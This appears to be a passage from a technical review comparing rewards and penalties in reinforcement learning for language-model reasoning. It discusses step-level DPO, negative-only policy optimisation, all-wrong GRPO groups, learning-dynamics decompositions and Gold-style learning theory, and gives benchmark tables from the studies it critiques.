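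Step-level credit therefore reduces noise when the model samples its own answers. It matters more with a small or fixed set of answers, where such errors may never cancel out.

### Training on the step that went wrong

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues tested step-level credit with a fixed dataset. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems modelled on those in GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2 on them, then sampled wrong solutions from the fine-tuned models. They estimated the Q-value of every step in each wrong solution and cut the text after the first step with the lowest value. They then used DPO, with a correct solution as the preferred answer and the shortened wrong one as the rejected answer.

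Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed twice as much synthetic data to match the accuracy reached by adding right solutions that the model had generated itself, and eight times as much to match adding step-level pairs. Ordinary DPO, with complete wrong solutions as the rejected answers, did not improve on supervised fine-tuning. The wrong solutions came from the same model in ordinary DPO and in the step-level pairs, so the benefit depended on how the training used them.

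The factor of eight refers to the number of problems and solutions, not computing time. The method needs many extra samples because it takes eight wrong solutions to each problem and completes each one repeatedly from every step. Each training pair also includes a right solution, so the experiment does not show what wrong solutions can achieve alone.

Wrong solutions also helped correct a fault of training on right ones. In a problem about saving for a $100 wallet, one solution with the right final answer includes the step 100 × 2 = 200, which it never uses. The verifier checks only the final answer, so positive-only training makes this pointless step more likely. Setlur and colleagues inserted such steps into right solutions and found that training on them made the model less accurate. Step-level training with wrong solutions then raised its accuracy by more than 6%. Adding pairs that reject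 the pointless steps within right solutions reduced errors further on MATH.

Step-level training needs a starting model that makes informative mistakes. On an artificial task, finding a path through a graph, it quickly reduced errors when the starting model had little or moderate fine-tuning. When the starting model had memorised the training examples, step-level training did no better than further fine-tuning. That model solved the training problems from memory, so the estimated Q-values revealed no faulty step.

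Setlur and colleagues prove that, for ideal pairs of steps that follow the same earlier text, step-level DPO has the same optimum as maximising the sum over steps of

log p(step) × exp(A/β),

where A is the step's advantage and β is the same setting as in the DPO loss. Their practical method only approximates this, because the right and wrong solutions usually differ from the start. The exponential is always positive, so no step in this objective receives a penalty. With β = 0.5, the two good steps in the pen problem would each have a weight of 1.22, and the faulty one a weight of 0.25. A model can therefore use what wrong answers show about individual steps by imitating some steps less than others.

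### Useful steps in wrong solutions

*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to imitate wrong solutions. The long worked solutions came from an open dataset generated with DeepSeek's R1. One training set had 19,000 solutions with right final answers, and the other had 19,000 solutions to the same problems with wrong final answers. Accuracy on AIME problems, in percent, was as follows:

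| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.00 | 13.33 |
| Trained on right solutions | 52.75 | 39.42 |
| Trained on wrong solutions | 41.67 | 34.00 |

Imitating wrong solutions produced about three-quarters of the gain from imitating right ones. The exact share is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, training began from Qwen2.5-14B-Base, but the untrained model in the comparison is the Instruct version. Imitating right solutions led to scores 11 points higher on AIME 2024 and 5 points higher on AIME 2025 than imitating wrong ones, and these differences do not depend on which untrained model is used.

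Yang and colleagues found that the wrong solutions often contained useful habits, such as checking a result, correcting an error or trying another approach. A model can learn these habits even when the final answer is wrong. This complicates the idea that wrong answers help by marking a boundary, since most of what the model learned here had little to do with whether the final answer was right. Negative-only training might also destroy these habits, because a penalty on the whole solution penalises them too.

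Their own method is designed to keep those habits. It divides each wrong solution into steps, and a general language model and a smaller model trained to grade individual steps judge each one. If both accept a step, the method multiplies the penalty on it by a coefficient between −1 and 1. A value of 0 removes the penalty, and a negative value turns it into a reward.

They applied this method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using a fixed set of 32 answers to each of 2,069 problems. The method outperformed DPO, TOPR and an offline version of GRPO on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Requiring both judges to agree worked better than using either one alone. Fine-tuning on only the right answers lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 7.5 points, and similar training had also harmed the smaller distilled model in Tang and colleagues' experiments. All the methods that also used wrong answers did better, but none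 used wrong answers alone.

### Negative examples in learning theory

Mathematical results about negative examples go back to 1967, when E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could identify a language from examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) builds on his framework, in which a language is a set of strings, such as all the true statements in some world. The learner knows a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and sees a sequence of examples from the true one. It succeeds if, after some finite number of examples, its guess is right and stays right.

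A simple case shows why right examples may not be enough. Suppose one candidate language is the set of all positive integers, and each of the others leaves out a single integer. If 17 hasn't appeared after a million examples, it may be missing from the language or may appear later. If a learner always guesses "everything", it will never be right when a number is missing. It could instead guess "everything except the smallest number not yet seen", which is eventually right if a number is missing, but then its guess keeps changing if none is. No strategy works for every candidate.

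Labelled examples solve the problem. If the sequence also includes numbers labelled as outside the language, the learner can guess "everything" until it sees one. The same approach works for any countable list of candidates if the learner always guesses the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of the true one disagrees with it about some string, and the learner rules that candidate out when the string appears with its label.

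Kalavasis and colleagues apply this to generating text. They ask for a generator that eventually produces every valid string it has not seen and no invalid ones. They prove that token-by-token generators cannot do this from right examples alone for any collection of languages that Gold's learner cannot identify, which includes most collections of interest. For these collections, a generator that covers the whole language must also produce invalid strings. With labelled examples, the task becomes possible for every countable collection, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples.

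Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a similar result for detecting false outputs. To decide whether a model produces false statements, a detector that learns from true statements alone must also be able to identify the language. A detector that learns from statements labelled true or false can always decide this eventually.

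One of their examples is mistaken. They claim that detection is impossible when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2 and so on. But the smallest multiple of any number is the number itself, so a learner can guess the smallest number it has seen and will eventually be right. The theorem does not depend on the example.

### How far the theory applies to gradient training

The idealised learners resemble language models in some respects. Pretraining data is mostly text to imitate, with few explicit examples of what not to write, and a verifier's marks are the kind of labels Gold's learner needs. Karbasi et al. and Kalavasis et al. both take their results as support for training with feedback.

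However, the proofs require both right and wrong examples, and wrong examples alone have the opposite weakness. Suppose the language is either the even numbers or the even numbers plus one odd number. A learner that sees only numbers outside the language can never tell whether 17 is in the language or just hasn't come up yet. If 17 is in the language, a single right example would show it. The theory therefore supports using rewards and penalties together and gives no reason to prefer penalties alone.

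The learners also differ from a neural network. They have unlimited computing power and clean data, receive no prompts, and only have to succeed after some unknown number of examples. One label can eliminate a candidate for good, whereas a gradient update changes probabilities slightly and may affect unrelated answers. The theory is also only about which strings a generator can produce. A softmax model gives every string some probability, so by these definitions it covers every language but also always produces invalid strings.

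The source of the examples also differs. In Gold's setting, they come from outside the learner, so a string's absence means little. In RLVR, the model generates the answers that the verifier marks, and positive-only training skips an answer only after the verifier has marked it wrong. Gold's contrast between correct examples alone and examples labelled right or wrong is therefore closer to the contrast between pretraining and RLVR than to that between positive-only and negative-only training.

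### When only a failed check is reliable

The case for penalties over rewards is clearer when a check can prove an answer wrong but cannot prove it right. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes two tests may fail a third. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided verifiability. They measured it on Qwen3-4B before training, using tasks for which they also had a complete check. The table gives percentages, except for the last column, which shows by how many percentage points their negative-only method later led GRPO at pass@16.

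| Task and check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the check rejected | Lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100.0 | 20.7 | 91.3 | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 100.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 3.4 |
| TACO, public tests | 100.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 | 3.6 |
| ZebraLogic, format and basic constraints | 100.0 | 73.0 | 34.8 | 5.0 |
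| OlympiadBench, the model's own judgement | 95.8 | 46.3 | 12.5 | 0.9 |

CodeContests and TACO contain programming problems, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and OlympiadBench contains competition problems. Except on OlympiadBench, the checks test conditions that every correct answer must meet, so they never reject a correct answer.

The method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), treats accepted answers as unlabelled and penalises only rejected ones. For each problem the model samples G = 16 answers, of which the check accepts c. The loss is

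(c/G)^γ × (1/G) × Σ L(y),

where the sum runs over the rejected answers y, L is the Negative Preference Optimization loss, and γ is normally 1. The factor (c/G)^γ is the group weight. It is zero when the check rejects every answer, because nothing then indicates where the removed probability should go. With γ = 1, a problem on which 80% of the answers fail gets the same total penalty as one on which 20% fail. Without the group weight, the harder problem would get four times as much.

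To test the group weight, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on TACO and measured pass@16 there and on three other programming benchmarks.

| Method | TACO | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-only training as in Zhu and colleagues | 18.39 | 38.67 |
| No group weight (γ = 0) | 17.82 | 38.53 |
| γ = 0.5 | 19.30 | 39.55 |
| γ = 1 | 19.52 | 41.44 |
| γ = 2 | 18.73 | 39.55 |

The group weight improved every result, and γ = 1 was best. But GRPO scored 15.89 on TACO, so simple negative-only training accounted for more than two-thirds of NOPO's advantage over GRPO.

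### Trading first-attempt accuracy for coverage

The clearest differences between NOPO and GRPO appear when the number of attempts changes. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, in percent.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.04 | 33.51 | 41.18 | 51.05 |
| GRPO | 37.23 | 40.74 | 43.75 | 48.54 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.39 | 37.01 | 47.63 | 63.60 |
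| NOPO | 26.87 | 40.58 | 50.47 | 66.95 |

GRPO scored more than ten points higher than NOPO with one attempt but 18 points lower with 512. For a user who needs one working program, rewarding answers that pass an incomplete check worked much better. NOPO barely improved first-attempt accuracy on CodeContests, and on LiveCodeBench it scored 25.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 26.0%.

At 512 attempts, Weighted-REINFORCE's lead over GRPO is more than four-fifths as large as NOPO's, although Weighted-REINFORCE still gives accepted answers a small reward. Most of NOPO's lead therefore does not require giving up rewards entirely.

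Xu and colleagues argue that NOPO works because it never reinforces wrong answers that slip past the check. With fresh samples, however, it does reinforce them on average. The group weight changes the size of a problem's average update but not its direction. So at the start of training, when the loss penalises at full strength, that update points the same way as one that rewards every accepted answer, including the wrong ones.

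Even so, the share of accepted CodeContests programs that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% under NOPO but rose under GRPO. Sampling noise could account for this. GRPO directly reinforces whichever faulty program happens to pass, and may lead the model to favour it, whereas NOPO spreads the gain in probability over all the answers the check would accept.

The set-up limits how much these results show. In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same problems, though training used only the incomplete checks. But when they trained on CodeContests and tested on three other programming benchmarks, NOPO averaged 29.5% at pass@16, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model, so its advantage is not confined to the training problems. Long training dominated by penalties can also make entropy grow out of control, and when they saw this happen,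 they used the last checkpoint saved beforehand.

NOPO's lead over GRPO was largest on CodeContests, where accepted answers are most reliable. This suggests that avoiding false acceptances is not the main benefit, because the lead should then be largest where accepted answers are least reliable. Xu and colleagues find a clearer link between NOPO's lead and the share of wrong answers that the check catches. On OlympiadBench, the check caught only one wrong answer in eight, which left little to penalise. NOPO's lead almost disappeared there, and with the larger Qwen3-8B, GRPO did slightly better.

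## Why the explanations have not merged into one theory

The explanations do not exclude one another. A single penalty can have an unequal gradient, move probability to the runner-up, leave other answers likely and carry information about a mistake. A theory that merged the explanations would have to predict which effect matters most in a given training run, and few experiments separate the effects. Attempts at a common mathematical account mostly agree about the first update after sampling, but positive-only and negative-only training have the same average effect at that step anyway.

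### Where the predictions differ

Four changes to an experiment would help to tell the explanations apart. The table shows what each explanation implies. In it, "the gap" means how far negative-only training leads positive-only training at large k. Most entries are inferred from the proposed mechanisms, because the original papers do not give predictions in this form.

| Change | Unequal gradients | Where probability goes | Diversity and prior | Information in wrong answers | Test so far |
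|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far more answers per update | Gap remains if training reuses answers | Gap disappears | Gap shrinks | Gap disappears | Neither Zhu nor Tang and colleagues ran one |
| Almost no chance of a right answer | Penalties do more damage | No benefit | No benefit | Little benefit | Partial, on problems where every answer is wrong |
| Random errors instead of near misses, with equal probability | No change | No change | No change | Less benefit | Partial, but Hamdan and Yuret did not match probabilities |
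| Old answers instead of fresh ones | Penalties grow and the model may collapse | Probability concentrates on the likeliest answer | Less benefit | Benefit remains | Yes, but mostly with rewards and penalties together |

Using more answers per update removes sampling noise. The average updates are equal under fresh sampling, so the gap should then vanish whichever explanation is right. Seeing which ordinary setting brings it back would help tell the explanations apart. If the gap returned with small batches, random drift between right answers would be a likely cause. If it returned when training reused each batch several times, clipping and unequal gradients would be more likely causes.

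GRPO also adds noise. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the weight on an answer depends only on how many answers in the group are right and wrong. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is √7, or 2.65, and that of each wrong answer is −0.38. The right answer therefore gets seven times the weight of each wrong one, even if it was a lucky guess.

The near-miss test would separate the information explanation from the others most clearly. The softmax formula contains only probabilities, so penalising either of two equally probable wrong tokens has the same effect on the other tokens at that position, however close each is to being right. An experiment could pair wrong solutions of equal length and probability, one with a single faulty step and the other wrong throughout, and penalise only one kind in each run. Shared weights could still produce a difference because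 a near miss has more in common with right answers. The experiment would therefore also need to track the probability of right answers.

Le Roux and Arnal and their colleagues found that penalising old answers at full strength can damage training, whereas Setlur and colleagues obtained large gains from a fixed set of wrong solutions by cutting them off at the faulty step. These results can both be true because a wrong answer can contain useful information that a crude penalty doesn't use.

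### Problems on which every answer is wrong

In an ordinary GRPO group, the advantages sum to zero, so penalties always come with rewards. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that raising one answer's advantage lowers others. When every answer in the group is wrong, GRPO makes no update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes such a group as containing no preference among its answers. If a modified method learns from these groups, the benefit must come from moving probability away from the wrong answers as a whole or from treating some wrong answers as worse than others.

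Such groups can be common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 16 answers per problem and found that nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35% at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and performance. But a model that is weaker for any reason fails on more problems, so the correlation does not show that the missing updates caused the weaker performance.

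In theory, penalising all the answers equally should help. If P is the probability of a right answer, the average penalty on a wrong answer changes the weights in the direction

−(gradient of log p(y), averaged over wrong answers) = (gradient of P) / (1 − P).

This holds even when every sampled answer happens to be wrong, because the samples are independent. But individual updates are noisy. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.01 and two wrong answers have 0.60 and 0.39. Penalising either wrong answer raises the right answer's logit by 0.01. It also changes the most likely answer's logit, by −0.40 if the model sampled that answer and by +0.60 if it sampled the other wrong one, although the average change is only −0.006. So nearly all of the movement in a single update is between the two wrong answers.

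A right answer provides a far stronger signal. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) proposes a method that makes further attempts at a problem when a whole group fails, and inserts a reference solution if it accepts none of them. The paper proves that, if the inserted answers follow the model's own distribution over right answers, the average update is proportional to the gradient of log(P/(1 − P)). This splits into

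(gradient of P)/P + (gradient of P)/(1 − P),

where the first term comes from rewarding the inserted answer and the second from penalising the failures. With P at 1%, the reward contributes 99 times as much as the penalties.

### A uniform penalty on failed groups

In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a uniform penalty. They add an imaginary right answer to each group when calculating advantages. In a group of eight wrong answers, each then has an advantage of about −1/3 instead of zero. In a mixed group with one right answer in eight, the right answer's advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.76, and each wrong answer's falls from −0.35 to −0.50. The method also clips penalties sooner than rewards to keep training stable.

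They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and scored it by the area under its pass@k curve for k from 1 to 256, so a higher score means better results over the range as a whole.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.33 | 81.04 |
| Imaginary answer and new clipping, without all-wrong groups | 30.54 | 84.37 |
| Imaginary answer and new clipping, with all-wrong groups | 31.28 | 86.09 |

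The all-wrong groups account for a quarter of the gain on AIME and a third on AMC. The rest comes from the changes to mixed groups, which contain right answers to compare with.

Another of their experiments makes even this smaller effect harder to interpret. They gave the imaginary answer the minimum reward instead of the maximum, which leaves every advantage in an all-wrong group at zero and strengthens rewards relative to penalties in mixed groups. This version scored 29.06 on AIME and 84.29 on AMC, lower than the full method but higher than GRPO on both. So a change in the opposite direction produced more than half of the full method's improvement on AMC. Nan and colleagues report one figure per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

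The strength of the penalty also matters. Using four imaginary right answers instead of one roughly doubled the penalty on an all-wrong group, and the scores fell to 28.85 and 84.21. Nan and colleagues report a run that collapsed with a fixed penalty of −1 and a reward of 0.1, the values in Weighted-REINFORCE. The model solved fewer and fewer problems completely while its wrong answers surged. They attribute the collapse to penalising all-wrong groups without normalisation, but the size of the penalty could be the cause, since −1 is three times as strong as the penalty in their own method.

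### Comparing wrong answers with one another

LENS, the method in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, differs in how it treats a group in which every answer is wrong. It measures the model's confidence c in an answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The penalty is proportional to c/(D − c), where D is twice the highest confidence in the group. LENS then subtracts the group's average from each penalty.

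For three wrong answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the penalties are 1, 0.8 and 0.5 before scaling. Subtracting each penalty from the average gives advantages of −0.23, −0.03 and +0.27, so the least confident wrong answer receives a reward. LENS moves probability from confident mistakes to less confident ones, whereas Nan and colleagues' method pushes down the group as a whole.

The team applied this rule to all-wrong groups only, to mixed groups only, and to both. The percentages below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH.

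| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.88 | 82.80 |
| LENS in mixed groups only | 57.42 | 83.20 |
| LENS in all-wrong groups only | 58.14 | 83.40 |
| LENS in both | 58.64 | 83.40 |

At pass@1, the all-wrong groups alone produced about 70% of the full method's gain. This is the best evidence that ranking wrong answers can help when a group has no right one. However, the comparison used only one training run per method, and the updates were very small. The published formula divides the penalties by the group size of 16 and multiplies them by 0.25, so no advantage in an all-wrong group can exceed 1/64 in magnitude. The smallest non-zero advantage in an ordinary GRPO group of that size is more than 16 times as large. More runs would show whether such weak updates produce a gain of 1.26 points.

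Xu and colleagues did the opposite in NOPO, which gives all-wrong groups zero weight. On Qwen3-8B, NOPO averaged 52.13% at pass@16 over five benchmarks, compared with 49.35% for the same loss without the group weight and 48.27% for GRPO. But the group weight also reduces the penalties in mixed groups. Even at the smallest exponent they tried, 0.5, a group with one accepted answer in 16 gets a quarter of its full weight. A cleaner comparison would drop the all-wrong groups and leave the others unchanged.

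The three sets of results may conflict only because the penalties differ in strength. Very weak penalties on all-wrong groups helped slightly in LENS, and moderate ones helped in Nan and colleagues' method. Full-strength penalties preceded a collapse with that method and did worse than NOPO. None of the three papers tested this directly by applying both a uniform and a confidence-based penalty to the same model at several strengths.

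### A formula for one update

The most general attempt at a common account is the learning-dynamics decomposition of Ren and Sutherland, which predicts how training on one example changes the model's response to another. Ren presents it as a unified perspective that explains behaviour under supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. In the version that Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give for a single output token, training on output y in context x changes the log-probabilities in another context x′ by approximately

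−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y),

where η is the step size.

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the training context, and it gives the sign and size of the push on each token. K is the similarity kernel, a matrix describing how a push on the logits in x changes the logits in x′ through shared weights. A is the softmax term, which turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting their average, weighted by the probabilities in x′.

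For the prompt about Australia's capital, penalising Sydney pushes the logits of Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Suppose another wording of the question gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the kernel passes on half of each push. The logits there would change by −0.20, +0.15 and +0.05 times the step size. Subtracting their probability-weighted average, +0.07, gives log-probability changes of −0.27, +0.08 and −0.02 times the step size. The penalty makes Canberra more likely under the new wording but Melbourne slightly less likely, even though Melbourne's logit rises.

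The decomposition brings several explanations together. Unequal gradients concern G, redistribution at one position concerns A and G, and the spread of penalties to similar answers concerns the kernel, K. But the decomposition calculates the effect of any update, whether it helps or harms the model. It doesn't predict which kind of training gives the better model unless the kernel and the training data are known.

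It also cannot explain the main experimental gap in terms of a single average step. The formula is linear in G, while A and K are the same for rewards and penalties, so equal average updates produce equal average changes in every context. Any difference must come from what the approximation leaves out, from random variation that affects later samples, or from training settings that make the average updates unequal.

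### From one update to a training run

The approximation leaves out terms proportional to the square of the step size, which are small when the steps are small. Over a whole training run, the bigger problem is that A and G change with every update, because they contain the model's probabilities, and K changes with the network's internal representations. In RLVR, the model also generates its own training examples, so an early random update affects which answers are sampled and penalised later. Adding up the effects would require recalculating every term at each step, and the updates depend on those samples. The Adam optimiser also changes the kernel, because it rescales each weight's update.

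Measuring the kernel K even once is hard. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it has more than 22 billion entries for each pair of contexts. Lu and colleagues could not compute it directly for a model with seven billion parameters, so they used an approximation and considered only the first output token. They were studying why models that learn to refuse harmful requests also start to refuse harmless ones that look similar. The first token often determines whether a model refuses, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a long mathematical solution will be right.

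One study found that the overall size of the kernel between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts, measured by its norm, stayed high and fairly stable throughout supervised fine-tuning. If the kernel were equally stable in RLVR, predictions over many steps would be easier. But a norm has no sign, so it can be large whether a penalty in one context makes right answers in the other more likely or less likely.

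### Building penalties from a model of right answers

Other accounts begin with the distribution that training should produce. Let q be the model that generated the answers, and split it into its right answers q₊ and its wrong answers q₋:

q(y) = P × q₊(y) + (1 − P) × q₋(y).

Taking the average of log p(y) over each part, for any model p in training, gives

P × (average over right answers) = (average over all answers) − (1 − P) × (average over wrong answers).

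The left side is the objective for imitating correct answers. On the right side, the first term trains the model to imitate everything the old model wrote, which anchors it to that model, and the second term penalises wrong answers. Penalising wrong answers with a suitable anchor is therefore the same objective as imitating correct ones.

In *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reasoning to add negative examples to expectation maximisation, a method that otherwise imitates only successful outputs. Their objective works with rewards, penalties or both, and includes a term that keeps the model close to a reference model. They show that a model can learn from negative feedback alone when this term is strong enough.

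In the earlier example, the right answers, A and B, have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the wrong answers, C and D, have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. At full strength, the anchor's rewards for C and D cancel their penalties of 0.5 and 0.2, leaving only the rewards for A and B. At half strength, C and D keep net penalties of 0.25 and 0.10, and the objective improves without limit as their probabilities approach zero. This explains why penalties on fixed data need an anchor or a brake. But Zhu and colleagues' negative-only training had no anchor and relied on new samples instead. The derivation alone does not explain why this substitute works so well in some models and fails in others.

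*Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning* (2025) uses the same split to derive Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT). If p is a model of the right answers, the old model implies a distribution of wrong ones,

(q(y) − P × p(y)) / (1 − P).

NFT trains p so that the observed wrong answers become likely under this implied distribution, which makes them less likely under p. With R for the ratio p(y)/q(y), a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong answer a penalty of

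P × R / (1 − P × R).

When the model has not yet moved from q, R is 1 and the penalty is P/(1 − P). At a success rate of 25%, the penalty is one-third of the weight on a right answer, the same ratio as in GRPO's advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. The paper proves that the two methods are equivalent in strictly on-policy training. In off-policy training, the penalty shrinks as the wrong answer becomes less likely. If R has fallen to 0.1, the penalty in this example is 0.026 instead of 0.33.

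*Don't Waste Mistakes* reaches the same balance by fitting a model of whether each answer is correct. Its general penalty has the form p/(D − p), where D is the problem's difficulty. Under one assumption about which right answers to prefer, the weight becomes 1/(D − 1), with D equal to 1/P, where P is the success rate. This weight equals P/(1 − P), the odds of success, although the paper describes it as the success rate.

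These derivations give a principled reason for weaker penalties on hard problems. They also imply no penalty when P is zero, so the update that LENS makes on an all-wrong group depends on its practical substitute for D, which is twice the highest confidence. LENS needs this substitute because its formula estimates D from right answers, and an all-wrong group has none. None of the derivations explains why negative-only training would preserve more answers than positive-only training with fresh samples.

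### The policy mirror descent analysis

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, analyse an algorithm behind the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models. Policy mirror descent looks for the model with the highest expected reward after subtracting a cost for moving away from the current model q. The exact solution is

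p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where r is the reward, τ sets the cost of moving, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Estimating Z from a few answers is unreliable, so the practical algorithm replaces log Z with the mean reward divided by τ. It then fits log(p(y)/q(y)) to the advantage divided by τ, using squared error.

This replacement changes what the algorithm optimises. Xu, Lu and colleagues derive the exact solution with unlimited samples and prove that the replacement adds a second penalty, which grows with the square of the change in an answer's relative probability. As a result, the algorithm reduces the probability of wrong answers much less when the model is rarely right. For rewards of 1 and 0 and a τ of 0.1, their formulas give the following shares of a wrong answer's probability left after one complete update.

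| Success rate before the update | Exact mirror descent | Practical algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09% | 46% |
| 20% | 0.02% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.7% |

This gives another reason to weaken penalties on hard problems, as NOPO and NFT also do. The analysis shows that the practical algorithm is less sensitive to errors from small samples when success is rare. In the experiments, training with the practical algorithm was stable, while fitting the exact target was unstable and could collapse.

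On Qwen2.5-7B, the practical algorithm averaged 19.58% on AIME 2024 and 2025, compared with 13.80% for GRPO, when both made 16 updates from each batch. An ordinary policy gradient on fresh answers scored 18.49%, so stale data may account for most of GRPO's deficit. The practical algorithm's main advantage over fresh sampling was that it ran 4.6 times as fast. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the practical algorithm's best average was 44.01%, compared with 32.24% for GRPO.

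The proofs about sampling error assume that the set of possible models is finite, that it contains the ideal solution, and that no answer's probability changes by more than a fixed factor. The analysis treats each whole answer as one action, so it omits the tokens that answers share. The algorithm's first update is the ordinary policy gradient with the mean reward as the baseline. The analysis can explain why training on both good and bad answers becomes more stable, but it does not address the gap between training with only rewards and training with only penalties. The main results give average accuracy over 32 answers, which cannot show whether the algorithm preserves pass@k at large k.

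### Different losses and different measures

Part of the disagreement comes from using "negative signal" for several different methods. Log-probability penalties, unlikelihood training, DPO and Negative Preference Optimization push against an output with different strengths as it becomes less likely, so a conclusion about one may not apply to another.

Studies also measure success differently. Zhu and colleagues report pass@k for k up to 256, Nan and colleagues combine pass@k scores into the area under a curve, and unlearning studies measure forgetting and general ability. The choice of measure can change which method ranks higher. On CodeContests, for example, GRPO and NOPO swap ranks when the number of attempts rises from one to 512.

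Counting the problems a model solves before and after training would help show whether a higher average hides losses. With 512 attempts at each of the 239 CodeContests problems, Qwen3-4B solved 122 before training and 160 after NOPO. The trained model solved 40 problems that the original had not and failed on only two that the original had solved. So the higher average does not hide many losses in this case, although Xu and colleagues tested on the same problems they used for training.

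### From tokens to whole answers

A result about one softmax does not carry over directly to answers made of many tokens. Suppose a model chooses between two opening steps, each with a probability of 0.5. The first leads to the right answer 10% of the time and to a wrong answer otherwise. The second always leads to a different wrong answer. The right answer therefore has a probability of 0.05.

Suppose the model takes the first opening and gets the problem wrong. If the three complete answers were options in a single softmax, a penalty with a step size of 0.1 would raise the right answer's probability to 0.0502. A token-level penalty also makes the first opening less likely, and because the right answer needs that opening, its probability falls to 0.048. A theory that treats each complete answer as a single option therefore gives the wrong sign for this update, although penalties on answers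 that use the second opening make up for the drop on average.

Longer solutions have many such choices, and the same idea can be worded in many ways. To predict whether a penalty helps, a theory would have to specify which parts of a wrong answer are also needed in right answers. Similarity in wording or internal representations is only indirect evidence of this.

Deng and colleagues compared GRPO with training on right answers alone, using a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the penalties, the likelihood of right answers rose more on some problems and less on others. So even within one model, the same kind of penalty can hold back right answers on one problem and help them on another.

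### Dependence on Qwen and mathematics

Many of the experiments relevant to a common theory use Qwen models and mathematics problems. Nan and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Xu, Lu and colleagues tested two other Qwen models on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve even when rewards carry no information about correctness, so a method's success may depend on habits or memorised answers specific to that model. The NOPO experiments also cover programming and logic puzzles, but still use Qwen models.

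LENS is a partial exception because its experiments include Llama. In the main comparison, it raised Llama's pass@1 on MATH from 54.09% to 56.63% and pass@16 from 72.70% to 75.34%, averaged over two training runs. Its test of all-wrong groups alone also used Llama, but only on mathematics. Repeating that test on programming problems, with several runs and a uniform penalty for comparison, would show whether ranking wrong answers helps outside the setting where most of these theories arose.
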